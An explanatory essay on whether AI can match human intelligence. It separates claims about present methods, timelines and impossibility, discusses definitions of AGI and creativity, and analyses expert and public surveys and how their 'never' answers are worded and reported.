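# Can AI Ever Match Human Intelligence? Expert and Public Opinion, and the Objection from Creativity

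## What is being claimed when people say AI can or cannot match human intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people use their minds for, such as reasoning, planning and using language. Researchers and philosophers have disagreed from the start about whether such machines can match people in general, and not only at single tasks like chess. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which many people remember as the birth of the field, began with the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey of experts, opens by quoting this conjecture. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) points out that creativity was also among the proposal's aims.

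Seventy years later, the conjecture is still in dispute, partly because people use the sentence "AI will never match human intelligence" to make several different claims.

### Not with present methods, not soon, or never

Someone who doubts that AI will match human intelligence may mean that today's methods will not get there, however much computing power and data engineers add. They may instead mean that nobody will manage it within a certain period, such as thirty years. Or they may mean that no possible machine will ever do it, which is the only one of these claims that uses the word "never" literally.

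"Never" is the strongest claim, since it implies both "not soon" and "not with present methods", and neither of them implies "never". The two weaker claims are also independent of each other. Even if present methods cannot match human intelligence, somebody could find a better method next year. Present methods might also work but need decades of further hardware development.

Imagine an engineer, Marta, who works with AI systems every day. She has concluded that they cannot go on learning from experience as people do, and that larger versions will have the same defect. She answers "very unlikely" when a survey includes the question of whether scaling up current approaches will produce human-level AI. But she also thinks the brain is a physical system, and sees no reason why engineers could not one day build something else that does the same job. She answers "2075" when asked when such a machine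 will exist. A journalist who saw only her first answer might wrongly count her among the people who say human-level AI is impossible.

Real respondents divide in the same way. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machines, and let people choose several answers. Of the respondents, 32.5% chose methods "currently completely unknown", and 17.8% chose a separate option saying that no method ever will. Both of Marta's opinions also appear in the 2025 report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its contributors found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack a structured memory of events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Yet the chapter on robots and other AI with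 bodies reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building agents that perform at human level or beyond.

These claims also need different evidence. The claim that AI will never match human intelligence needs an argument about all possible machines, because failed attempts cannot prove it, though a single success would refute it. Experiments can settle the claim that AI cannot do so with present methods, provided the speaker says which methods, since those of 2026 differ from those of 2023.

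### What a machine does and what it has inside

A performance claim is about what machines can do, such as pass an exam, prove a theorem, or write a novel that readers admire, and it can be tested by observation. An inner claim is about what machines have or lack inside, such as understanding or experience, regardless of what they can do.

Boden distinguishes two claims about computers and creativity. Some people believe that no computer could "really" be creative, even if its work equaled the best that humans have made, because the creativity would lie entirely in the programmer. Boden treats this as a philosophical question without a clear answer. She finds that the same people typically also believe a computer could not produce work that even looks creative, which is a factual claim she thinks is mistaken.

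Engineers usually define human-level AI by performance. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose "levels" of general AI in *Position*, and their first principle is to focus on capabilities rather than processes. By their definition, a machine could qualify without being conscious or understanding things as people do. They chose this approach partly because scientists have no agreed method for determining whether a machine is conscious. They add that research into the mechanisms inside trained systems may one day make it possible to measure processes too.

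Two people can therefore watch a machine prove a theorem and agree on every fact about its output, yet disagree about whether it understood the proof. Someone might then argue that because the machine does not understand mathematics, it will never discover any. This argument moves from an inner claim to a performance claim, so it needs a further premise, that discovery requires the kind of understanding the machine lacks. The argument depends heavily on that premise, which is easy to leave unstated.

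### HLMI, AGI and superintelligence

Even a claim purely about performance must specify how good that performance has to be. Surveys of experts often use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for machines that do human work as well as people. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a behavioral definition, and they avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because it tends to meet resistance. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also later thought they should have explained "most", which could refer to most of the professions on a list or to the professions that most working people have.

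*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, keeps the term HLMI but defines it more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." These tasks include physical ones, and the same questionnaire asked about folding laundry and wiring a house. An older wording comes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, where participants estimated when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence".

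These definitions differ widely. Suppose a machine does the work of accountants, translators, programmers and most other professions as well as a typical practitioner, but at twice the price, and cannot wire a house. It is HLMI by Müller and Bostrom's definition. It falls well short of Grace and colleagues' definition because it is too expensive, is only as good as people, and cannot do every task. The AI@50 wording leaves out price and includes abilities that no employer pays for, perhaps a sense of humor or feeling. A respondent who counts conscious experience as an aspect of intelligence might answer "never" to that question while expecting machines to take over every job, though the word "simulate" could be read as not requiring actual experience.

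Much smaller changes to the question also affect the answers. Respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that machines would be able to do all tasks by 2047, but when asked about all occupations, they gave even odds for 2116. Yet a machine that can do every task should be close to doing every job. The gap may be a wording effect, in which people answer differently because of how a question is phrased, not because their beliefs have changed. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains it.

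Outside surveys, the usual term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that equals people across most cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, calls AGI "a family of related concepts". These concepts differ on whom the machine must equal and at what. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and counts a score of 100% as AGI. In 2025 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%, with zero for storing new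 long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, but a single term like "human-level" hides this kind of unevenness.

Morris and colleagues define levels of AI performance using percentiles. Their "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, and "Exceptional" means the 99th. They compare AI only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge a machine's English prose against that of fluent English writers, not that of all people.

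The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarizes an interview in which Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal from full AGI, the most useful distinction for the argument about creativity. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Someone who thinks machines cannot make great discoveries has a reason to deny that full AGI is possible, but that belief alone is no reason to deny that minimal AGI is, since most people never make great discoveries either.

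Some researchers reject human intelligence as the standard for AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favors measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but the question of whether machines can do what people do still makes sense even if people are specialists of a sort.

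Superintelligence is a higher standard. Müller and Bostrom quote Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The comparison is with the best people, and the superiority has to be broad, so a machine that beats everyone only at chess or at predicting the shapes of proteins does not qualify. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets an even higher standard, defining superintelligence as more capable than large organizations of humans.

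Better definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they share a definition.

### What counts as creative

Psychologists usually count an idea or a product as creative if it is new and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough, since a random string of letters may be new but worthless. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden adds that it must also be surprising. Her "ideas" include recipes, jokes and scientific theories as well as poems, and she regards creativity as an aspect of ordinary intelligence that everyone has to some degree. If she is right, a machine with no creativity could not match even an average person's intelligence.

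An idea can be new to the person who has it or new in history. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a raveled sleeve. Shakespeare wrote that four centuries earlier, but the thought is new to the girl, and it would be odd to deny that she was being imaginative. Boden calls this psychological creativity. Most ideas that are creative in this sense have occurred to someone before. Historical creativity is the special case in which, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had the idea before.

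The distinction helps avoid judging AI unfairly. Boden recalls that the AI pioneer Seymour Papert warned against the "superhuman human fallacy", the habit of declaring that AI has failed because it cannot match the greatest human achievements, which most people cannot match either. With machines, though, it can be harder to establish that an idea is new to the system than that it is new in history. One can ask the girl whether she has read *Macbeth*, but a system trained on a large share of the world's writing very probably had the line in its training data.

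According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), several philosophers also require that a creative thing be made by an agent. On this view, a snowflake may be new and beautiful, but it isn't creative because nobody made it. This condition concerns how the thing came about, so a person who adopts it may have built an inner claim into the word "creative" before looking at anything a machine has produced.

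### How language models learn, and what they could do by late 2026

Most of the current argument is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers first train an LLM to predict text, using an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training reduces the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The model learns the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry to the extent that they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in.

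Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so that it follows instructions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores them. The task may be to solve a mathematics problem with a known answer, write a program that passes certain tests, or write a proof that software can check. Training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The prediction stage rewards the model for matching what somebody wrote, but reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards it for solutions that work, and a solution that no person has written down can earn full marks. Anyone who bases an argument on LLMs being "only text predictors" has to account for both kinds of training.

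By late 2026, systems of this kind were doing work that until recently required specialists. Examples listed by Genewein and colleagues include a proof that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. AI also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted the repairs. Some of this is still very expensive to run, and none of it amounts to doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Genewein and colleagues describe human-level AGI as still to come, perhaps within a decade or less.

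## What do AI experts expect, and how many have said "never"?

Most AI researchers who have answered surveys expect human-level AI within this century or not long after it, and few have said it will never come. The large exception is a 2006 conference vote in which 41% chose "never". Respondents to a 2025 survey answered a question about present methods, but some news coverage made it look as though "never" had become the majority opinion.

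### Early polls

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. He asked how many years it would take computers to show intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom take five points from Michie's graph: nobody chose five years, 1% chose ten, 17% twenty, 19% fifty, and 25% more than fifty. The twenty-year and fifty-year forecasts were for 1992 and 2022, and both were too early. The shares add up to only 62%, and Müller and Bostrom do not explain the rest, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the 67 would have said "never".

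The 41% comes from the AI@50 conference, where participants voted on the earliest that machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who voted, 50 chose "never", 50 chose more than fifty years, and 23 chose something sooner.

The audience included every living participant of the 1956 workshop, many other prominent researchers, and graduate students. *AI@50 Survey*, a summary of the poll by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, cites the writer Luke Muehlhauser's warnings that many of the voters were probably college students and that some may have taken the question to be partly about machine consciousness.

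Two other votes from the same day make the second warning more plausible. Participants voted on when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, and 19 of 89 (21%) said "never". When the question was about the brain's architecture, only 15 of 110 (14%) did. If all 110 also voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, then at least 22 of the 50 who said "never" to that question expected people to understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Perhaps they thought that intelligence has aspects, such as feeling, that a simulation of thought would leave out. Or they may have expected people to gain the knowledge but never manage to build the machine.

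### What a "never" tick meant in 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. They asked respondents by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI exists, meaning AI that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical human. For each probability, respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". Müller and Bostrom asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

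Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" at the 10% mark, seven (4.1%) at the 50% mark and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% mark. A consistent person ticks "never" at the 90% mark if they think the chance that HLMI will ever exist is below 90%, even if they put it at 85%. So two respondents put the chance below 10%, five between 10% and 50%, and 21 between 50% and 90%. Most of the 28 thought HLMI more likely than not to arrive eventually, so it would be wrong to report that 16.5% of experts say "never".

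About 30 respondents, the 17.8% mentioned earlier, chose the option that no method will ever contribute to HLMI, yet only seven answered "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely. Unless many people left the second question blank, more than twenty of the 30 named such a year despite having said that no method would help produce HLMI. Some may have meant that no single method would be enough.

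The median answer was 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, but Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers when calculating these medians. This hardly affects the 2040 figure, since only seven people answered "never" for a 50% chance. For a 90% chance, 28 people did, and the median would be later than 2075 if their answers were counted as later than any year given.

### The gap between 2047 and 2116

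Grace and colleagues provide the best record of how expert opinion has changed, because they asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022 they contacted researchers who had published at one of two leading conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 they widened the pool to six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) responded. They asked separately about HLMI in their stricter sense, which covers every task, and "full automation of labor", which covers every occupation.

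| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The year by which experts gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

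Grace and colleagues derived these years from three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent supplied. They fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's pairs, giving that person's probability that the milestone would be feasible by year t. They then averaged the curves, F(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t), and reported the year when the average reaches 50%. These years are therefore not medians of the kind Müller and Bostrom gave.

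Only half of the respondents had a natural way to say "never". They were asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, and some typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number. Grace and colleagues kept these answers, counting them in 2023 as 100 million years and in 2022 as the latest year that anyone else had given. Someone who typed "never" for all three therefore has a probability curve that stays near zero, which pulls the average down and makes the reported year later. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone who answered 0% for 40 years might think HLMI is impossible or expect it in two centuries.

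Grace and colleagues describe this procedure but do not report the number of "never" answers. They have published the anonymized data, so anyone could count those answers for the first half.

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 makes it hard to get a reliable date from these surveys. Grace and colleagues gave each question to a random subset of respondents, so it is unlikely that one question went to more optimistic people. The gap also exceeded 60 years in all three surveys, so it isn't specific to the 2023 survey.

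The questions differed in more than their use of "tasks" or "occupations". Before people estimated when machines could do every occupation, they made estimates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first may well lead people to give a later date. Also, only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

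Even the format of the answer had a large effect. Respondents asked to give years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years ahead, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years ahead. Researchers also estimated how far their own area had moved toward human level since they joined it, and Grace and colleagues extended that rate into the future to get 19 years. That figure applies to single areas of research, not to everything at once. All this suggests to me that many AI researchers expect HLMI within decades, but that most do not have a particular date in mind.

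### Why 76% did not say "never"

The survey that made headlines in 2025 accompanied AAAI's report on the future of AI research. It drew 475 responses, 67% from academia and 19% from corporate research. About a fifth of the respondents were students, and just over half were in North America. In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

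This is almost exactly the "not with present methods" claim. The question was about scaling up current approaches, so it leaves open whether they would work with one important addition.

In the same survey, AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. Symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, dominated AI before neural networks did. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* also interprets the survey as showing that the vast majority of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough, and that most thought symbolic AI would have to supply what was missing. Respondents who estimated a minimum share presumably thought some mixture of techniques would work, although the question left little room to disagree.

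The 76% is probably not a share of all 475 respondents either, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with bodies, so the group that answered about AGI may have been much smaller, and more interested in AGI than the rest.

Journalists changed the claim when they reported it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* says the question was about scaling up large language models, which is narrower than "current AI approaches". The headline of Ticong's (2025) *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* says 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal", though the article correctly mentions current approaches. Someone who reads only the headline will think these researchers said something close to "never".

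The forecast is also difficult to test. Respondents answered by early 2025, and developers have always changed their methods as well as scaling them up. If a system reaches AGI after several changes to its training, the 76% could still say that scaling alone was not enough.

### Asking a panel to predict itself

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers to a question about AGI that allowed for the possibility that it will never arrive. The answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. This wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and also included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. As a rough indication of the panel's size, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a different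 question in both this wave and the first.

LEAP panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A system still qualifies if it costs up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. This definition requires more skill than Müller and Bostrom's, which uses a typical human as the standard. Unlike the HLMI of Grace and colleagues, it leaves out physical work and allows the system to cost more than human labor.

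The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement will come before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will come by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption.

It would be easy to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the year depends on the 80%. To remove the condition, multiply:

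P(agreement by year t) = P(agreement before 2100) × P(agreement by year t, given agreement before 2100)

This gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). The chance reaches 50% somewhere in between, perhaps in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two questions as if one person had given both answers. The remaining 20% includes "never", but also AGI after 2100, AGI that costs too much to meet the definition, and AGI that most of the panel refuses to recognize.

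The panelists were predicting the panel's opinion rather than AGI itself. Critics had already raised this problem about an earlier LEAP question. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer titotal examined a question on how fast AI would progress by 2030. Panelists had estimated what percentage of the panel would pick "rapid progress" as the best description in 2030. The institute's report presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance that progress would be rapid. The institute corrected the wording after the criticism.

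Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose she also expects the panel to recognize it 90% of the time if it happens, and to see it by mistake 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will say "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above her own 23%. The real question was even more confusing because respondents had to give a percentage of people rather than a probability. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

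The 2026 AGI question avoids that last confusion because it calls for a probability, but the first problem remains. An expert who is certain that AGI will arrive, but thinks there is a one in five chance that most colleagues will never admit it, should answer 80%. An expert who gives AGI only a 75% chance should also answer 80% if they trust the panel to recognize it and think there is a one in five chance that the panel will be fooled if it doesn't arrive (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8). The problem also affects the forecast year, which is when most panelists will agree that AGI has arrived, possibly some time after the first system meets the definition.

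The institute asks in this way because people may still be arguing in 2030 or 2050 about what has happened, but researchers can score a forecast of the panel's verdict. Ezra Karger of the institute also argues that it is useful to learn what a stubborn panelist expects other experts to say, whatever that panelist thinks. titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable but recommends also asking people for their own view, which seems right to me.

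Other surveys have the same difficulty. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, 49% of respondents thought it unlikely that there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, 45% thought it likely, and 6% did not know. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 but also expects decades of disagreement about whether it counts would answer "unlikely".

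### Why the "never" figures do not form a trend

Put in order of date, the figures seem to show doubt collapsing after 2006 and then returning stronger than before.

| Survey | Who answered | What machines had to do | Doubtful answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at a conference | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | "Never" | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Probability never reaches 10%, 50% or 90% | 1.2%, 4.1%, 16.5% |
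| AAAI, 2025 | Up to 475 people | Reach AGI by scaling up current approaches | "Unlikely" or "very unlikely" | 76% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | LEAP experts | Convince most of the panel of AGI before 2100 | Chance that this will not happen | 20% (median) |

Each row covers different people, a different milestone and a different way of expressing doubt. The first three results are shares of respondents, and the last is the median probability respondents gave. The figures could differ about this much even if no researcher had changed their mind between 2006 and 2026.

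Experts' forecasts can differ by years depending on which milestone they are asked about. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, who gave even odds of a machine passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize only five years later, by 2045.

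Researchers would have to ask similar samples the same question, with a "never" option, over many years to learn whether that answer has become rarer. The surveys by Grace and colleagues come closest. They show expected dates moving earlier, but that doesn't mean fewer people think HLMI is impossible.

### Who answers, and how well they forecast

People who think human-level AI is a confused idea may not bother to fill in a questionnaire about when it will arrive. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's, calling it biased and "a waste of time". To check whether others like Dreyfus were missing, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to reply. Three did, and two of them expected HLMI earlier than was typical for their group. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents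 expected it later, but 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, so we can learn little from the check about the people most opposed to the question.

Enthusiasts were more likely to reply to the survey. Among participants of two 2012 conferences on AGI, 65% replied, compared with 29% of the hundred most cited AI authors and 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. The conference participants supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and many of them had attended because they wanted the field to pursue general AI. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2040, the same as for the whole survey, while the median for the most cited authors was 2050.

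Grace and colleagues did more to reduce and measure nonresponse bias. They paid respondents $50, kept the invitation vague about the survey's content, and compared a random sample of respondents with a sample of people who hadn't answered. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least a thousand citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to answer. Since respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than others, a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

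Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that people with an ideological interest in the subject did not dominate the survey. It also means most estimates came from people who hadn't thought very hard about the question before.

Experts who build AI systems aren't necessarily good at predicting their progress. In 2023 researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. That put the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest, but by late 2026 AI was already producing new mathematics in large quantities. AI also nearly reached one of the LEAP panel's year-end forecasts while the survey was still open. The forecast was for a measure from METR, which evaluates AI models, of how long a software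 task can be, in hours of expert human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The best model's result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Experts are not always too cautious, since Michie's respondents in 1972 were too optimistic. But recent errors suggest that the later dates in these surveys are less reliable than they may seem, at least for work that software can do without a body.

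### What researchers mean by "intelligence"

Researchers who give different dates may also be imagining different things. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed people in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. They recruited through mailing lists and social media and got 303 complete responses, mostly from academics in Western countries. Many others stopped when the questions moved from their background to intelligence. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers who volunteer for such a survey find it hard to say what they mean by "intelligence".

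Of those who went on, 86% picked generalization from a list of ten criteria as relevant to intelligence, 83% picked adaptability and 83% picked reasoning, with no significant differences between fields. Only 23% picked having a body.

They agreed less about which systems meet these criteria. Only 29% called current LLM-based systems intelligent. The share was about 56% among students and about 23% among senior researchers. About 60% disagreed that future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent, though only 16% disagreed strongly, compared with 31% for current systems. In a list of living things and machines, LLM-based systems ranked between ants and amoebas by the number of researchers who called them intelligent. These answers predate the systems of 2026. Most respondents (62%) also said that no adequate test of intelligence exists.

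Højer and colleagues also let people add their own criteria. Only 35 did, but several wrote that an intelligent thing must be self-aware, alive or conscious. The same view of intelligence may have added to the "never" votes at AI@50.

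## What does the public believe?

In polls of the British and American public, at most about one person in five rules out machines ever becoming more intelligent than people. Doubts about whether machines can be creative are much more common. Few pollsters define words such as "intelligent", so respondents have to decide for themselves what the question means.

### Will robots overtake people?

Twice a year, the polling firm YouGov asks adults in the US and Britain which statement about robots they most agree with. Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2026) lists the American options: that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that they could overtake us in the future, that they never will, "none of these", and "don't know". YouGov surveyed just over 1,000 American adults in each of eleven waves between January 2021 and the end of 2025. The British version, *How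 intelligent Brits think robots are*, has about 2,000 respondents per wave.

In TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023), 50% of the British respondents surveyed in October 2023 said robots would overtake humans in intelligence in the future, 19% said they never would and 18% did not know. TruePublica counts the other 13% as people who thought neither statement applied. But if the British survey offered the same answers as the American one, that 13% also includes anyone who thought robots were already more intelligent.

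In an undated and apparently older British poll by YouGov, almost the same share, 20%, answered "never". Another 38% said robots would overtake people, and 21% said they already had. Older people were more doubtful, with 26% of those over 55 saying "never", compared with 12% of those aged 18 to 24.

These figures probably overstate how many people think machines will never match us, because the statement is about robots becoming *more* intelligent than humans. Someone who expects machines to equal people at everything but never surpass them has to choose "never".

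The word "robots" is ambiguous too. In the older British poll, 61% counted automated machines such as driverless cars and robot vacuum cleaners as robots, 49% counted assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and 22% counted self-checkout tills. GovAI's *Appendix C*, from a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes a test of how much such words matter. Each person saw one of four terms, such as "robotics", and picked the technologies they connected with it. The term significantly affected whether people picked industrial robots, driverless cars or Google Search, though not social robots. It is hard to say whether this ambiguity raises or lowers the "never" share, because people who picture a vacuum cleaner may be more likely to answer "never" than people who picture the highly intelligent robots often seen in films.

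I have found few comparable polls from other countries. In YouGov's undated *Here's how UAE residents feel about working with robots*, a third of residents of the United Arab Emirates said that robots had already overtaken humans in intelligence. Among those aged 18 to 29, the figure was 39%. The large international surveys in Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* cover excitement, nervousness, trust and jobs instead.

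### The same question about AI

YouGov has also asked Americans how likely it is that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people". The table compares the answers in YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), published about a year apart.

| Answer | March 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It already is | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 22% | 24% |
| Not very likely | 15% | 13% |
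| Not likely at all | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 17% | 19% |

The share who thought AI had overtaken people or was likely to do so fell from 60% to 54%, while the share who answered "not likely at all", the closest option to "never", rose from 9% to 14%. Each poll's margin of error is about four points for answers near 50% but closer to two and a half for answers near 10%, so the rise is probably real. Two polls can't establish a trend, but these give no sign that a year of rapid progress in AI made Americans more certain that it will surpass them.

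In 2026, 16% of Americans under 30 said "not likely at all", as did 9% of those aged 45 to 64 and 15% of those 65 and over, which does not match the age pattern in the British robot poll. Republicans (18%) gave that answer twice as often as Democrats (9%).

A few weeks before the 2026 poll, YouGov asked whether "any technology" would become more intelligent than people. The share who called this likely was almost the same as for AI (46% against 44%), but 19% said it had already happened, nearly double the figure for AI. Some of that 19% may have been thinking of calculators or search engines.

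### When respondents read a definition first

The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults, who read long definitions before answering. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette did the interviews between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

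"Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, including original scientific research from start to finish. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Of the respondents, 75% thought somebody would develop expert-level AI, 15% thought something would prevent it, and 10% were not sure. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67%, 23% and 11%.

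The answer chosen by 23% also covered prevention by governments, so they can't all be counted as believing superhuman AI is impossible. Some may think engineers could build it but expect a ban to stop them. A separate question about dates offered "never" as an answer, and Bryson Gillette reports that very few people chose it for either kind of AI. Another 30% figure from the survey, which is easy to misread, is the share who said that nobody *should* ever develop superhuman AI.

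The institute has an interest in the public seeing superintelligence as a real prospect, and the introductions may have encouraged that view. Respondents read that Google, OpenAI and others were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. The text described a controversy about whether companies should build these systems but didn't mention any disagreement about whether they could.

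Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 77% expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of the lowest. But among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, only 59% did, a smaller share than in the whole sample. The quiz scores don't purely measure factual knowledge, because the quiz apparently counted "AI cannot experience genuine emotions" as correct, which is a claim about inner experience.

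### Two polls that seem to disagree

In a YouGov poll from May 29 to June 1, 2026, 43% of Americans said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% said it was about the same and 17% said it was better. When YouGov asked from July 16 to 20 whether AI could think better or worse than "the average person", 29% said worse, 25% about the same and 33% better.

Sampling error is much too small to explain this, and a higher standard of comparison can hardly explain all of it. "Humans" may bring to mind Einstein and Shakespeare, while "the average person" is a lower standard. In the July poll, Americans put AI ahead of the average toddler by 45 points, the average high school student by 27 and the average college professor by one, so the standard clearly matters. Yet AI trailed in only one of that poll's 14 comparisons, by 4 points to the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, whereas it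 trailed "humans" by 26.

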